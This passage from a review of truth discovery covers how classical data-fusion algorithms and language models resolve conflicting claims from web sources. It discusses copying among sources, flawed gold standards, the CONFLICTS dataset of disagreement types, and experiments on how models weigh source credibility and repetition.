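On flights, eleven of the fifteen methods scored below voting because inaccurate sites copied from one another. One group of five such sites had an accuracy of .71, and another group of four had .53. When 50% to 60% of the sites supported the leading value, it was right only half the time. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement therefore gave the copying sites too much weight. 3-Estimates scored .708 and TruthFinder .793.

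When the researchers supplied the measured accuracies, every method beat voting. The failure therefore came from the accuracy estimates, not from weighting itself. PopAccu reached .925 without the measured accuracies, because it could treat the copied errors as popular false values.

In the stock data, copying was mostly harmless. Eleven sites relayed data from one market data company, Financial Content, and had an accuracy of .92. Trying to detect the copying hurt the results more than ignoring it did, because AccuCopy's detector made no allowance for numbers that were almost right. If two independent sites rounded a figure in the same way, the detector could count the result as a shared false value and give two good sources less weight.

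Compared with AccuFormatAttr, AccuCopy corrected 33 errors on stocks and introduced 136. On flights, where the detector did not have this problem with numbers, AccuCopy corrected 70 errors and introduced 10.

### Why more sources did not help

Li and colleagues also added the sites one at a time, beginning with those that gave the most correct values. Most methods did best with the first five stock sites or the first nine flight sites. Adding the remaining sites reduced the best result by 4% on stocks and 0.4% on flights.

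Ideal weights would prevent this decline, but when weights are estimated, each poor source can make some answers worse and distort the ratings of the other sources. On the flight data, most methods did much worse once the low-quality copiers were added, while AccuCopy, PopAccu and PooledInvestment hardly changed. Choosing a few good sources is an alternative to weighting all of them, but this experiment used the gold standard to order the sources. Without a gold standard, a user would first have to check a sample of each site's claims.

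More elaborate methods also took longer. Voting on the stock data took less than a second, AccuFormatAttr about four minutes and AccuCopy about fourteen.

### Twelve algorithms on five collections

Waguih and Berti-Équille rewrote twelve algorithms in a common framework and tested them on five collections, including the month of flight data. A different method won each time:

| Collection | Majority vote | Best other method | Its precision |
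|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | .980 | 3-Estimates | .994 |
| Flights | .821 | Accu | .911 |
| Weather | .631 | TruthFinder | .644 |
| City populations | .821 | AccuNoDep | .854 |
| Biographies | .707 | 2-Estimates | .709 |

For books, the table leaves out MLE, a maximum-likelihood method that had an accuracy of 1.000 on a specially reformatted version of the data. Its specificity, the share of false claims that a method rejects, was zero. Both scores are possible together only if the test contains no false claims, so the accuracy score is no evidence that MLE can tell true claims from false ones.

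The best method gained about three percentage points over voting on average, and most of that gain came from the flight data. This comparison overstates the methods' advantage because the best method was chosen after the results were known. The average precision of all the methods was lower than voting's on all five collections. Waguih and Berti-Équille conclude that no algorithm has a clear advantage over voting when running time is also considered.

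The flight result supports the earlier finding about copying. Accu, which estimates both accuracy and copying, scored .911. AccuNoDep, the same method without copy detection, scored .792, below voting. On the biographies, which came from 771,132 sources, the copy-detecting methods exceeded the time or memory limits.

The researchers also generated 9,120 artificial data sets with known true values. When most sources were reliable, nearly all the methods came close to perfect precision and differed by about a percentage point. When 80% of the sources were always wrong and each item had only a few different values, most methods did worse than random guessing.

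*From Appearance to Essence* (2017), a later comparison of twelve methods, also finds that none is consistently the best. Newer systems built on language models have not changed this. *MultiRAG* (2025) combines a language model with a graph of claims and a running record of each source's reliability. It outperformed earlier systems by an average of more than 10% on sparse data about books and stocks, but according to the paper, earlier methods can match or beat it on denser data about films and flights.

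### Language models as data-fusion tools

A simpler approach is to show a language model the conflicting claims and ask for the answer. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the book and flight data and on a film dataset. Each prompt listed each source's values for one book, film or flight. The researchers varied whether the prompt named the subject or used generic words such as "entity", whether it included a worked example, and whether it told the model to choose only from the listed values.

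They mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of true values found:

| Method | Book | Movie | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | .577 | .583 | .787 |
| Best classical method tested | .696 | .796 | .821 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best subject-specific prompt | .782 | .817 | .912 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best generic prompt | .531 | .786 | .912 |
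| GPT-4o | .777 | .739 | .812 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .798 | .804 | .336 |

With the right prompt, GPT-4o-mini beat four classical methods on all three collections. The margin was small for films and large for books and flights. Majority voting did badly on books and films partly because it returned only one value, even when a book had several authors or a film had several directors. The Latent Truth Model, the best classical method on both, allows for several true values, so it is the fairer comparison with GPT-4o-mini.

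The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Every generic prompt scored below even majority voting on books and below the Latent Truth Model on films. The researchers picked the best of eight subject-specific prompts using the test scores, which slightly favours the language model.

The choice of model also mattered. GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o-mini but fell below the best classical method on films and flights. Claude Sonnet did poorly on flights because its recall was .215. Its precision was .766, so the problem was apparently less that it chose wrong values than that it failed to return usable ones for most items. Both models used the prompts that had worked best for GPT-4o-mini, so the table is a poor guide to how well either could do, or to what current models can do.

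Part of the advantage on flights probably came from reading formats. Sources gave the same time in different ways, with or without a date, a time zone or "AM". Kucuk and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the classical methods, which compare the values as written. Li and colleagues first put the times in one format and allowed a ten-minute tolerance. In their study, voting scored .887 over the month and AccuCopy .987. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, and Kucuk and colleagues did not test AccuCopy. But a language model that beats a method on untidy data is not necessarily better at identifying which sources to believe, though it may still be useful for saving someone the work of tidying the data.

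### Had the model memorised the answers?

Book authors, film directors and flight timetables are public information, so the model may have seen them in training and answered from memory without weighing the claims. To test this, Kucuk and colleagues replaced flight identifiers such as "AA-1007-MIA-PHX" with labels such as "FLIGHT-001" and ran the prompts again.

The best score fell only from .912 to .905. The average drop over sixteen prompts was .014, and fifteen of them still beat the best classical method. Memorised timetables therefore explain little of the result. They could not have helped much, because the sources mostly agreed on scheduled times, where the model scored .99 or higher. The difficult items were actual departure and arrival times, which change from day to day, and the identifiers didn't include a date.

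The test leaves in place another kind of background knowledge, which concerns the sources themselves. The example prompt names the sources, including "aa" for American Airlines, and the gold standard for flights is the airlines' own websites, so a model could do well by following the airline whenever sources disagree. The worked example resolves both disagreements about times in the airline's favour. The example cannot be the whole explanation, since the best prompt didn't include it, but the model may prefer an official source without being shown. The classical methods could not use this knowledge because they treated "aa" as just another label.

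Such a preference would be sensible in practice, but it weakens the researchers' conclusion that the model relied mainly on patterns of agreement among the claims. Hiding the source names as well as the flight numbers would test that conclusion directly.

Memory is harder to rule out for books and films, which had no such test. The prompts included each book's ISBN or each film's title and year. Telling GPT-4o-mini to use only the listed values lowered its score on books from .776 to .727 without a worked example, and from .782 to .756 with one. These drops would be expected if some correct answers came from memory, although the instruction may also have stopped the model from tidying up badly written names. Even with the restriction, GPT-4o-mini beat the Latent Truth Model on books, but it could still have used memory to choose among the listed values.

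A model's memory can also lower a score. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to choose rules for resolving conflicts, such as taking the median or the most recent value, instead of choosing the values directly. The model wrote its own answers for about 30 well-known entities in each collection, and a program picked the rules that best reproduced them.

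Across collections about video games, companies and music, rules chosen with the model's answers were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 81.6% for rules chosen with answers that people had checked. Most of the gap came from companies, where the figures were 70.9% and 86.1%. Each collection had only 15 to 23 test entities, so small differences mean little, but the gap for companies has a plausible cause. The sources described companies at some point in the past, while the model gave their current headquarters and revenue. Letting the model search the web raised the company score only to 74.4%, since a search also tends to return current values.

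### When the gold standard is itself a vote

The gold standard for stocks was the vote of five financial sites (NASDAQ, Yahoo Finance, Google Finance, MSN Money and Bloomberg) that were also among the 55 sources. A method that copied their vote and ignored the other fifty sources would get a perfect score, even when the vote was wrong. If three of the five shared an error, a method that corrected it would be marked wrong.

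In the longer version of their paper, Li and colleagues compare three possible standards: NASDAQ's figures alone for 100 stocks, the vote of the five sites for the same stocks, and that vote extended to another 100 stocks. Majority voting generally scored lowest against NASDAQ alone and highest against the extended vote, which became the standard for the main results. NASDAQ gave 174 values that no other site did, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether these were errors or cases where only NASDAQ was right.

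The researchers also looked at 20 of the errors that the best method made on stocks. In four of them, the method had chosen a more precise value than the gold standard's, so it was not really wrong. If the same share held for all its errors, its precision would be about .944 instead of .930. That increase of .014 is more than half of the method's lead over voting.

The corresponding check on flights found that more than half the sites contradicted the airline in seven of 20 cases. The airline may well know best when its own aircraft left the gate, but no method that relies on agreement could have found the airline's answer in those seven cases, because at most three other sites gave it.

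The weather test raises a similar doubt. Waguih and Berti-Équille used the AccuWeather website as the standard and then looked for artificial data that produced similar scores. The closest match was data in which sources were right only 35% of the time, so either most weather sites were very poor or AccuWeather was a questionable standard.

Gold standards made by checking the items directly, such as the covers of 100 books, avoid this circularity but are small. A larger "silver standard" covers all 1,263 books in the same collection. According to *Data Sets for Data Fusion Experiments*, the page that distributes it, the compilers accepted an author list wherever different fusion methods agreed and checked the covers of the remaining books, of which there were more than 500. If all the methods made the same mistake about a book, the silver standard contains that mistake too, and the methods'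 wrong answers are scored as correct.

Sampling error adds to these problems. The counts of corrected errors imply that the flight standard contains only about 550 values, so AccuCopy's lead over PopAccu on the December day was about ten values. Its lead over voting was more than forty values, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Someone has to decide what each question means, even when the standard is large and carefully checked. In the stock study, Bloomberg had an accuracy of .83, the lowest of the five reference sites. Li and colleagues suggest that it may define measures such as earnings per share and dividend yield differently from the others. If so, some of the values counted as errors were correct under Bloomberg's own definitions.

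## Disagreements that are not errors

Sources can disagree without being wrong because they use different definitions, an item has several true values, a fact has changed, or the evidence is unsettled. A method that selects one value treats every other value as false, so it discards true answers and lowers the ratings of the sources that gave them.

### Several true values

Suppose a book has two authors and every seller lists both. The Bayesian methods require the probabilities of all the values for one item to add up to 1, so each author gets a probability of 0.5. Those methods set a source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, so sellers with perfect lists appear to be right half the time.

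Dong and colleagues avoid this by letting a whole list count as one value, but then two lists that differ by one name count as different answers. Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmartMTD* that a source naming Daniel Radcliffe and Emma Watson as the cast of a Harry Potter film partly supports one that also names Rupert Grint.

The alternative is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each name. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) shows that a plain vote still fails. In its example, IMDb lists Radcliffe, Watson and Grint, Netflix lists only Radcliffe, and BadSource.com lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. Grint and Depp get one vote each, so no threshold accepts Grint and rejects Depp.

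Netflix and BadSource.com both have an accuracy of one half over these four names, but Netflix omits two actors and adds nobody, while BadSource.com omits one actor and adds a false one. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Truth Model therefore gives each source two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of true values that the source lists, and *specificity* is the share of false values that it leaves out.

If a source covers a book but omits a name, the model counts the omission as a claim that the person is not an author. With *s* for sensitivity and *t* for specificity, the odds that a name is true are

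prior odds × (product of *s*/(1 − *t*) over the sources that list it) × (product of (1 − *s*)/*t* over the sources that omit it).

For example, suppose cautious booksellers often list only the first author, so they name 52% of true authors and 2% of the false names in circulation. Careless booksellers name 90% of true authors and 40% of false names. If half of all candidate names are true, both groups are right about 75% of names. Now suppose three independent sellers from the same group cover a book, and only one of them lists a second author:

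| | Using only the 75% accuracy | Cautious sellers | Careless sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for the seller that lists the name | 3 | 26 | 2.25 |
| Factor for each seller that omits it | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Chance that the person is an author | 25% | 86% | 6% |

The votes and accuracies are the same in both cases, but the right answer is different. If a seller often omits authors, a missing name is weak evidence that the person is not an author, but a name the seller adds is probably correct.

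The model estimates the two rates by Gibbs sampling. It first labels each name true or false at random. Then, for each name in turn, it uses each source's record on all the other names to compute the probability that the name is true, and draws a new label with that probability. After many rounds, it accepts the names that it labelled true at least half the time.

The model also needs a strong initial assumption that sources seldom add false values, or it could label true values false and false values true. For books, Zhao and colleagues gave each seller an imaginary record of 1,000 false names correctly omitted and 10 wrongly listed. A seller with few listings therefore keeps a specificity of about 0.99. If such a seller invents an author, about six similar sellers must omit the name to outweigh the claim.

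On 100 books with known authors, the model classified 99.5% of the names correctly. A majority vote on each name classified 88.0% correctly, because it missed 13.7% of the true authors. TruthFinder and Investment also scored 88.0%, by accepting every name. On 100 films with disputed directors, the model scored 89.2% and voting scored 82.1%. A version of the model that ignored omissions accepted every name in both tests.

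Voting did about as well as the model on books when it accepted any name that a fifth of the sellers listed, but a user without known answers could not have worked out which threshold to use. The model's estimates for the film data also differed widely between real sources. It estimated that Fandango listed 50% of true directors and left out 99% of false ones, while IMDb listed 91% of true directors and left out 90% of false ones.

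Sources can give different values that are all true when one value includes another. Li and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, in Hawaii and in the United States. A method that judges each value separately would still count a source that answers "Hawaii" as denying "Honolulu", unless it has the information that Honolulu is in Hawaii.

### Facts that have changed

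In the earlier example of five researchers' employers, four of the six false values were once true. Dong and colleagues' paper on changing data uses a version of the example with dates, in which Halevy was at UW until 2005 and DeWitt was at UWisc until 2008.

To use dates, Dong and colleagues estimate three properties of each source: its *coverage* (the share of real changes it records), *exactness* (how well it avoids wrong updates) and *freshness* (how quickly it records the changes it catches).

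Suppose a source still lists a restaurant that may have closed in the past week. Let *E* be the source's exactness, *C* its coverage, and *F* the share of the changes it catches that it records within a week. If the restaurant is still open, the probability that the source has made no update is *E*. If the restaurant has closed, that probability is *E*(1 − *CF*). The listing therefore multiplies the odds of closure by

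1 − *CF*.

In the study of Manhattan restaurants, MenuPages had a coverage of .66 and a freshness of .85, so a listing there multiplies the odds that the restaurant has just closed by 0.44. TasteSpace had a coverage of .44 and a freshness of .30, so a listing there hardly changes those odds, multiplying them by 0.87. The two sites had almost the same exactness (.98 and .97), but TasteSpace still listed 123 closed restaurants, while MenuPages listed 35.

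As more time passes since the supposed closure, *F* approaches 1 and the factors fall toward 0.34 for MenuPages and 0.56 for TasteSpace. They stay above zero because a site may never record a closure.

To date a change, the method calculates how well each possible date and new value would explain all the sources' updates, and picks the best combination. It repeats this until no further change explains the updates better, which produces a history instead of a single value. In the researcher example, the method dated Halevy's move to Google to 2003, then 2002, and finally 2005, the correct year, as its estimates of the sources' habits improved over three rounds.

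An AI assistant rarely has a record of each website's usual practices, but it can include a date in the data item. A page that gives Everest's official height as 29,029 feet is correct for 2019 but not for today. The publication date is only a rough guide, because a new page can repeat an old figure.

Language models don't reliably handle conflicts caused by changed facts. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) found in *When Facts Change* that smaller models rarely detect these conflicts. Larger models detect them but fail to act on their own judgement of whether the fact can change.

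### Unclear questions and unsettled ones

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years refer to different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of the first cars. These are claims about different data items, so a vote among them is meaningless. The remedy is to say which year belongs to which event.

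Similarly, the largest airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by land area and Atlanta by number of passengers. The stock study by Li, Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous definitions were the most common cause of conflict in the databases it examined.

Other questions have no agreed answer, however they are interpreted. Sources disagree about whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, and no observation would settle it. They also disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, which research could settle but has not. In both cases, a weighted vote presents the view of the larger or more trusted group as fact. It also lowers the trust ratings of sources that disagree with that group, so they count for less on ordinary factual questions.

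A few truth discovery methods allow for opinion. Li and colleagues describe one in which the accepted answer can depend on the user. It rates each source on truthfulness, completeness and bias, and weights claims by how much they matter to that user.

### Five types of conflict

Cattan and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, argue that an assistant should respond differently depending on why its documents disagree. They define five types and an expected behaviour for each, and they built a dataset called CONFLICTS to test whether models follow them:

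| Type | Example query | Expected behaviour | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without raising doubts | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise the views neutrally | 115 |
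| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer, with older ones optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source | 5 |

"Misinformation" includes honest mistakes. In the Prison Break example, one page gives the season's release date as May 30, 2017, but that is the day the season ended. It began on April 4.

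The 458 queries come from five existing datasets that are likely to produce conflicts, so the proportions don't represent ordinary searches. Each query has about nine search results. Because Google's snippets often left out the context that explains a disagreement, the researchers extracted the most relevant passage of up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) from each page.

Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then discussed their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. The annotators could see an answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written from each page, but were told to treat it only as a hint. They also wrote down the correct answer for the 228 queries that have a single one. They never used the "other" category.

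### How well models behaved

Cattan and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the expected behaviour, and it agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 answers. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it could reason before answering, and behaved as expected on 68.3% of queries:

| Type | Plain prompt | Model predicts the type first | Model receives the correct type |
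|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Conflicting opinions accounted for about half of the failures. Cattan and colleagues read 40 failed answers and found that, on queries where opinions conflicted, the model gave only one view or strongly favoured one. Missing information was not the main problem, since with the plain prompt the model's answers contained the correct value for 90.8% of the queries that had one, and the search results supported 96.2% of its factual sentences.

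On the no-conflict and outdated queries, the model often made the opposite mistake, hedging when a clear answer was available. In one of the paper's examples, the query is how many people have visited the International Space Station. A poor answer gives 258 as of May 2022 and adds that the figure is more than 260 in other sources, as if the figures were in dispute. A good answer gives 279 as of March 2024 and labels the lower figures as older.

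The same instruction can reduce one error and increase the other. Asking the model to predict the type of conflict first doubled its score on conflicting opinions but lowered its score by almost four points where there was no conflict. When the model wrongly identifies a conflict, it may hedge.

### Identifying the type automatically

Giving a model the correct type of conflict raised its score by 24 points on average, but an assistant has to identify the type itself. The best model that Cattan and colleagues tested did so correctly for 65.3% of queries.

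Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested whether cheaper models could do this in October 2026. They used 11 decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options and write no text. They gave these models the same definitions and search results as two versions of Gemini, and scored them on 406 of the queries:

| Model | Types identified correctly | Cost per 1,000 queries | Seconds per query |
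|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid d1 Ultra, the best decision model | 67.0% | $0.18 | 0.46 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1, the weakest | 50.0% | $0.24 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | $1.66 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | $3.65 | 2.18 |

Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. Ten of the 11 decision models matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, although with 406 queries a difference of less than about five points could be due to chance. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly better than eight of them. Khatri and colleagues also tried sending Gemini 3.8 Flash only the quarter of queries on which a decision model was least confident. For eight of the 11 models, the combined system was statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

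Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date in one test and ranked the pages by date in another. Neither change significantly affected the accuracy of any decision model. The researchers suggest that the models recognise outdated pages from wording such as "former" or "as of". If so, a stale page without such wording could be hard to detect.

The dataset has too few cases of misinformation to test that type, so the researchers created some by taking 96 queries without a conflict and rewriting one page for each to give a wrong answer. The decision models labelled between 7% and 67% of these as misinformation, and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52%. The decision model that caught the most also wrongly labelled 18% of the unaltered queries as misinformation, compared with 3% for Gemini. Most decision models assigned misinformation a higher probability when a page had been rewritten, but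 often not high enough to make it their top choice.

It is less clear how much predicted types improve the final answers. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with and without a predicted type. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge, adding the predicted type raised the share of answers showing the expected behaviour from 87.9% to 91.6%. There was no significant gain when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge. Providing the correct type improved the results with both judges.

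These scores are also a reason to doubt the 36.2% for conflicting opinions. Khatri and colleagues used the same plain prompt, and their main judge approved 82.4% of the answers to these queries. They had turned off the model's reasoning, and the hosted model may have changed since 2025, but the overall scores also differ widely when both studies had reasoning off (65.7% and 87.9%). The judges probably applied different standards, although each agreed with people about nine times in ten. In both studies, conflicting opinions were harder than complementary information or no conflict, but neither study reliably estimates how often a model fails.

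### Borderline cases

Annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. That question is easy to answer for "CI" in police work, which can mean either "confidential informant" or "circle inspector". It is harder to answer when studies disagree about whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. Cattan and colleagues give this as an example of contradictory research, but the studies could all be right if they looked at different kinds of pain.

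Models also have difficulty making this distinction. Khatri and colleagues asked a decision model called Jev 1.13 a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct, and used its replies to assign each query a type. It labelled 89 of the 102 queries about conflicting opinions as complementary. All 11 models did better when they chose directly among the five types.

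A single query can also involve several types of disagreement, which one label cannot capture. Among the heights given for Everest, 29,029 feet is outdated, 29,035 comes from a different survey, and figures with and without the snow on the summit are complementary. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (2026) instead tests whether models can group the different answers and explain why they differ. It has 1,814 real questions, 57.2% of which have explicit contradictions in the retrieved text.

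The borderline cases that matter most are public disputes about science in which one side is plainly wrong. A search for whether vaccines cause autism may return pages from health agencies that say no and from campaigners who say yes. This resembles a conflict of opinion, but large studies have found no link. A neutral summary would therefore create a false balance, and the behaviour expected for misinformation is more appropriate.

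Cattan and colleagues partly address this by saying that a model should present the "authoritative perspectives" in its sources. But the model then has to determine which sources have authority before it can identify the type of conflict, so identifying the type cannot be a neutral step that comes before deciding whom to believe.

The opposite error is to label a real dispute as misinformation and ignore the minority view. Khatri and colleagues warn that people could misuse cheap conflict classification to suppress such views. CONFLICTS contains only five natural cases of misinformation, too few to show how often models make either mistake.

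It helps to ask separately whether evidence could settle the question and whether it already has. Evidence has settled whether vaccines cause autism, so an assistant should say that they don't, even if it also mentions the claim that they do. Evidence could settle whether fasting helps people with diabetes, but the studies so far are small, so an assistant should include the disagreement in its answer. No evidence could settle whether humans are fundamentally good. An assistant can't judge the state of the evidence by counting its search results, because ten campaign pages may appear alongside a single review of all the studies.

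## How language models weigh conflicting sources

Truth discovery methods give each source a weight that anyone can inspect. A language model has no explicit source weights, so researchers infer what influences it by changing one part of the input, such as the name of a source, and measuring how the answer changes. Two studies from 2026 used this approach to test whether models favour credible sources, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, models consistently preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals, but in the second, they hardly distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones.

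### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, organisations and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a woman's date of birth. Each table had a label naming its source, such as the civil registry of an invented town or a social media user, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers used 7,440 of these conflicts and showed each in both orders.

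Because the subjects are fictional, no model can know the right answer from training. The sources are invented too, so any preference must come from the type of source and not from the reputation of a real newspaper. The measure compares the probability that a model gives to value A with and without the labels:

source preference = Pr(A | sources named) − Pr(A | no sources named).

Suppose a model is given two conflicting values, A and B. It gives A a probability of 50% without source labels, and 65% when the labels say A comes from a government and B from a social media user. Its preference for the government is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without labels removes any effect of the values themselves.

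Every model preferred a value with a named source to one labelled "No source available". When both values had sources, the models overall preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked government and newspapers above private persons and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The circulation preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so large numbers alone don't explain it. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

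When a model is asked which source is more credible, its answer doesn't reliably predict which source it favours when their claims conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases. The direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction in 139 cases and the opposite preference in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured young people over old people when their claims conflicted, but favoured old people when asked directly.

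The models also seldom abstained. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". With no sources named, nothing in the tables favoured either value, yet seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 3%, and only one gave it more than 50%.

### Repetition can outweigh credibility

Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media users, the most and least preferred types, and varied how the users' claim appeared:

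| Social media side of the conflict | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. They still preferred the government's claim when the table appeared once with two users named above it. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, but it affected the models about five times as much as a second user's name did.

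An instruction to assess source credibility and disregard "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking of sources.

The researchers also trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to ignore repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and adjusted a small set of added parameters in a second copy, the "student". Each training example had two versions, one with two tables and one in which one of those tables appeared twice. The student learned to minimise

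0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if its answer changes when a table appears twice. A short final round of training used only the first term.

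The sources in training were newspapers and private individuals, while those in the test were governments and social media users. When a claim from a government conflicted with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79%. When the claim was not repeated, the preference for the government also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. These results combine the training with an instruction to consider credibility, so they cannot be attributed to the training alone. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked on such tidy data. Duplicates are harder to remove from web pages, which repeat a claim in different words.

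In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) used passages from the web to test four models on controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The models first answered from memory, then read up to ten passages that all opposed their answer. Depending on the model, 63% to 68% of answers changed when the passages were separate, compared with 70% to 77% when they were paraphrases of a single passage.

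An OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, while the separate passages were unedited web text, including a bibliography entry in one published example. The paraphrases' clearer writing may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because with only one or two passages, separate passages changed more of Llama-3.1-70B's answers than paraphrases did. Paraphrases had the larger effect only as their number grew.

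Repetition had less effect on Llama-3.1-70B when it had already been given one passage on each side. It then needed more evidence to change its answer, and separate passages kept more of their influence than paraphrases did. Smaller models did not show this consistently.

The effect also depends on the model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes a simulated social media feed in which Gemma-3-4B rated repeated claims as more truthful. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated posts higher on every quality, not only truth. GPT-5-nano did not rate repeated content as more truthful and was mildly sceptical of it.

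Asking a model what influenced it is not a good way to detect the problem. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each one to check. The model named the right document on 26% of questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would have been right about 11% of the time.

### Reliable and unreliable news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials, using questions with numerical answers. The researchers asked a model a question, recorded its answer, then told it that a real, named news site had given a different or matching figure and asked for its current answer. The claimed figure was either correct or a third, half, two or three times the true one.

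The 132 sites were divided into six equal groups, one for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. The reliability scores summarise several published ratings of news sites, and the popularity scores are based on web links. This balanced design can separate the effect of popularity from that of reliability.

The main measures are:

- *Source discernment*, the rank correlation between how far the model moves its answer and how reliable the site is.
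- *Truth discernment*, the rank correlation between how far the model moves and how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's first answer.
- *Correct defence*, the share of correct first answers that the model keeps after reading a false claim.

To see how the second measure works, suppose a model's first answer for the number of countries in Africa is 50, when the true number is 54. Adopting a claim of 53 would reduce the error from 4 to 1, an improvement of 3. Adopting a claim of 40 would raise the error to 14, an improvement of −10. A discerning model should shift its answer further towards 53 than towards 40.

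| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .032 | .22 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | .06 | .08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .043 | .09 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .026 | −.043 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .029 | .16 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .025 | −.25 | 53% |

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, source discernment ranged from .019 to .06 across the 13 models. Overall, the ranks had a correlation of .03 with reliability and .07 with popularity. Popularity therefore mattered about twice as much, but it still accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in the ranks.

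Larger and newer models generally did better on truth discernment, although Qwen2.5-14B did worse than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Source discernment showed no steady trend, rising from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and then falling with GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model recognise an implausible number, but that judging a news site requires knowledge about that site.

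Updates are measured in each question's units, so an update can be millions for a country's population but only a few points for a percentage. This adds noise to a correlation across questions. The researchers also compared pairs of trials on the same question with the same claimed figure, and found that models changed their answer more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time. But that calculation counts ties as half, and models left their answer unchanged in 48% of all trials, so ties pull the result towards 50%.

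A model that starts with the right answer and accepts every claim gets a negative truth discernment score rather than zero, because it changes its answer most for the least accurate claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of −.25 may therefore partly reflect how often it accepted claims of any kind.

### What simple instructions change

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried four longer prompts. In one, the model was instructed to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and to shift its answer more for reliable sites. This raised source discernment to .089. The models' ratings correlated with the published scores at .41, so they were somewhat informative about which sites were reliable but often wrong.

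The models also failed to apply their ratings fully. With this prompt, the size of an update correlated at .46 with the model's own rating of the site. This shows that the measure can detect a strong effect despite its noise, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the near-zero results with the plain prompt.

No single prompt improved everything. Asking models to check first whether their original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers, and step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but it made models change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones.

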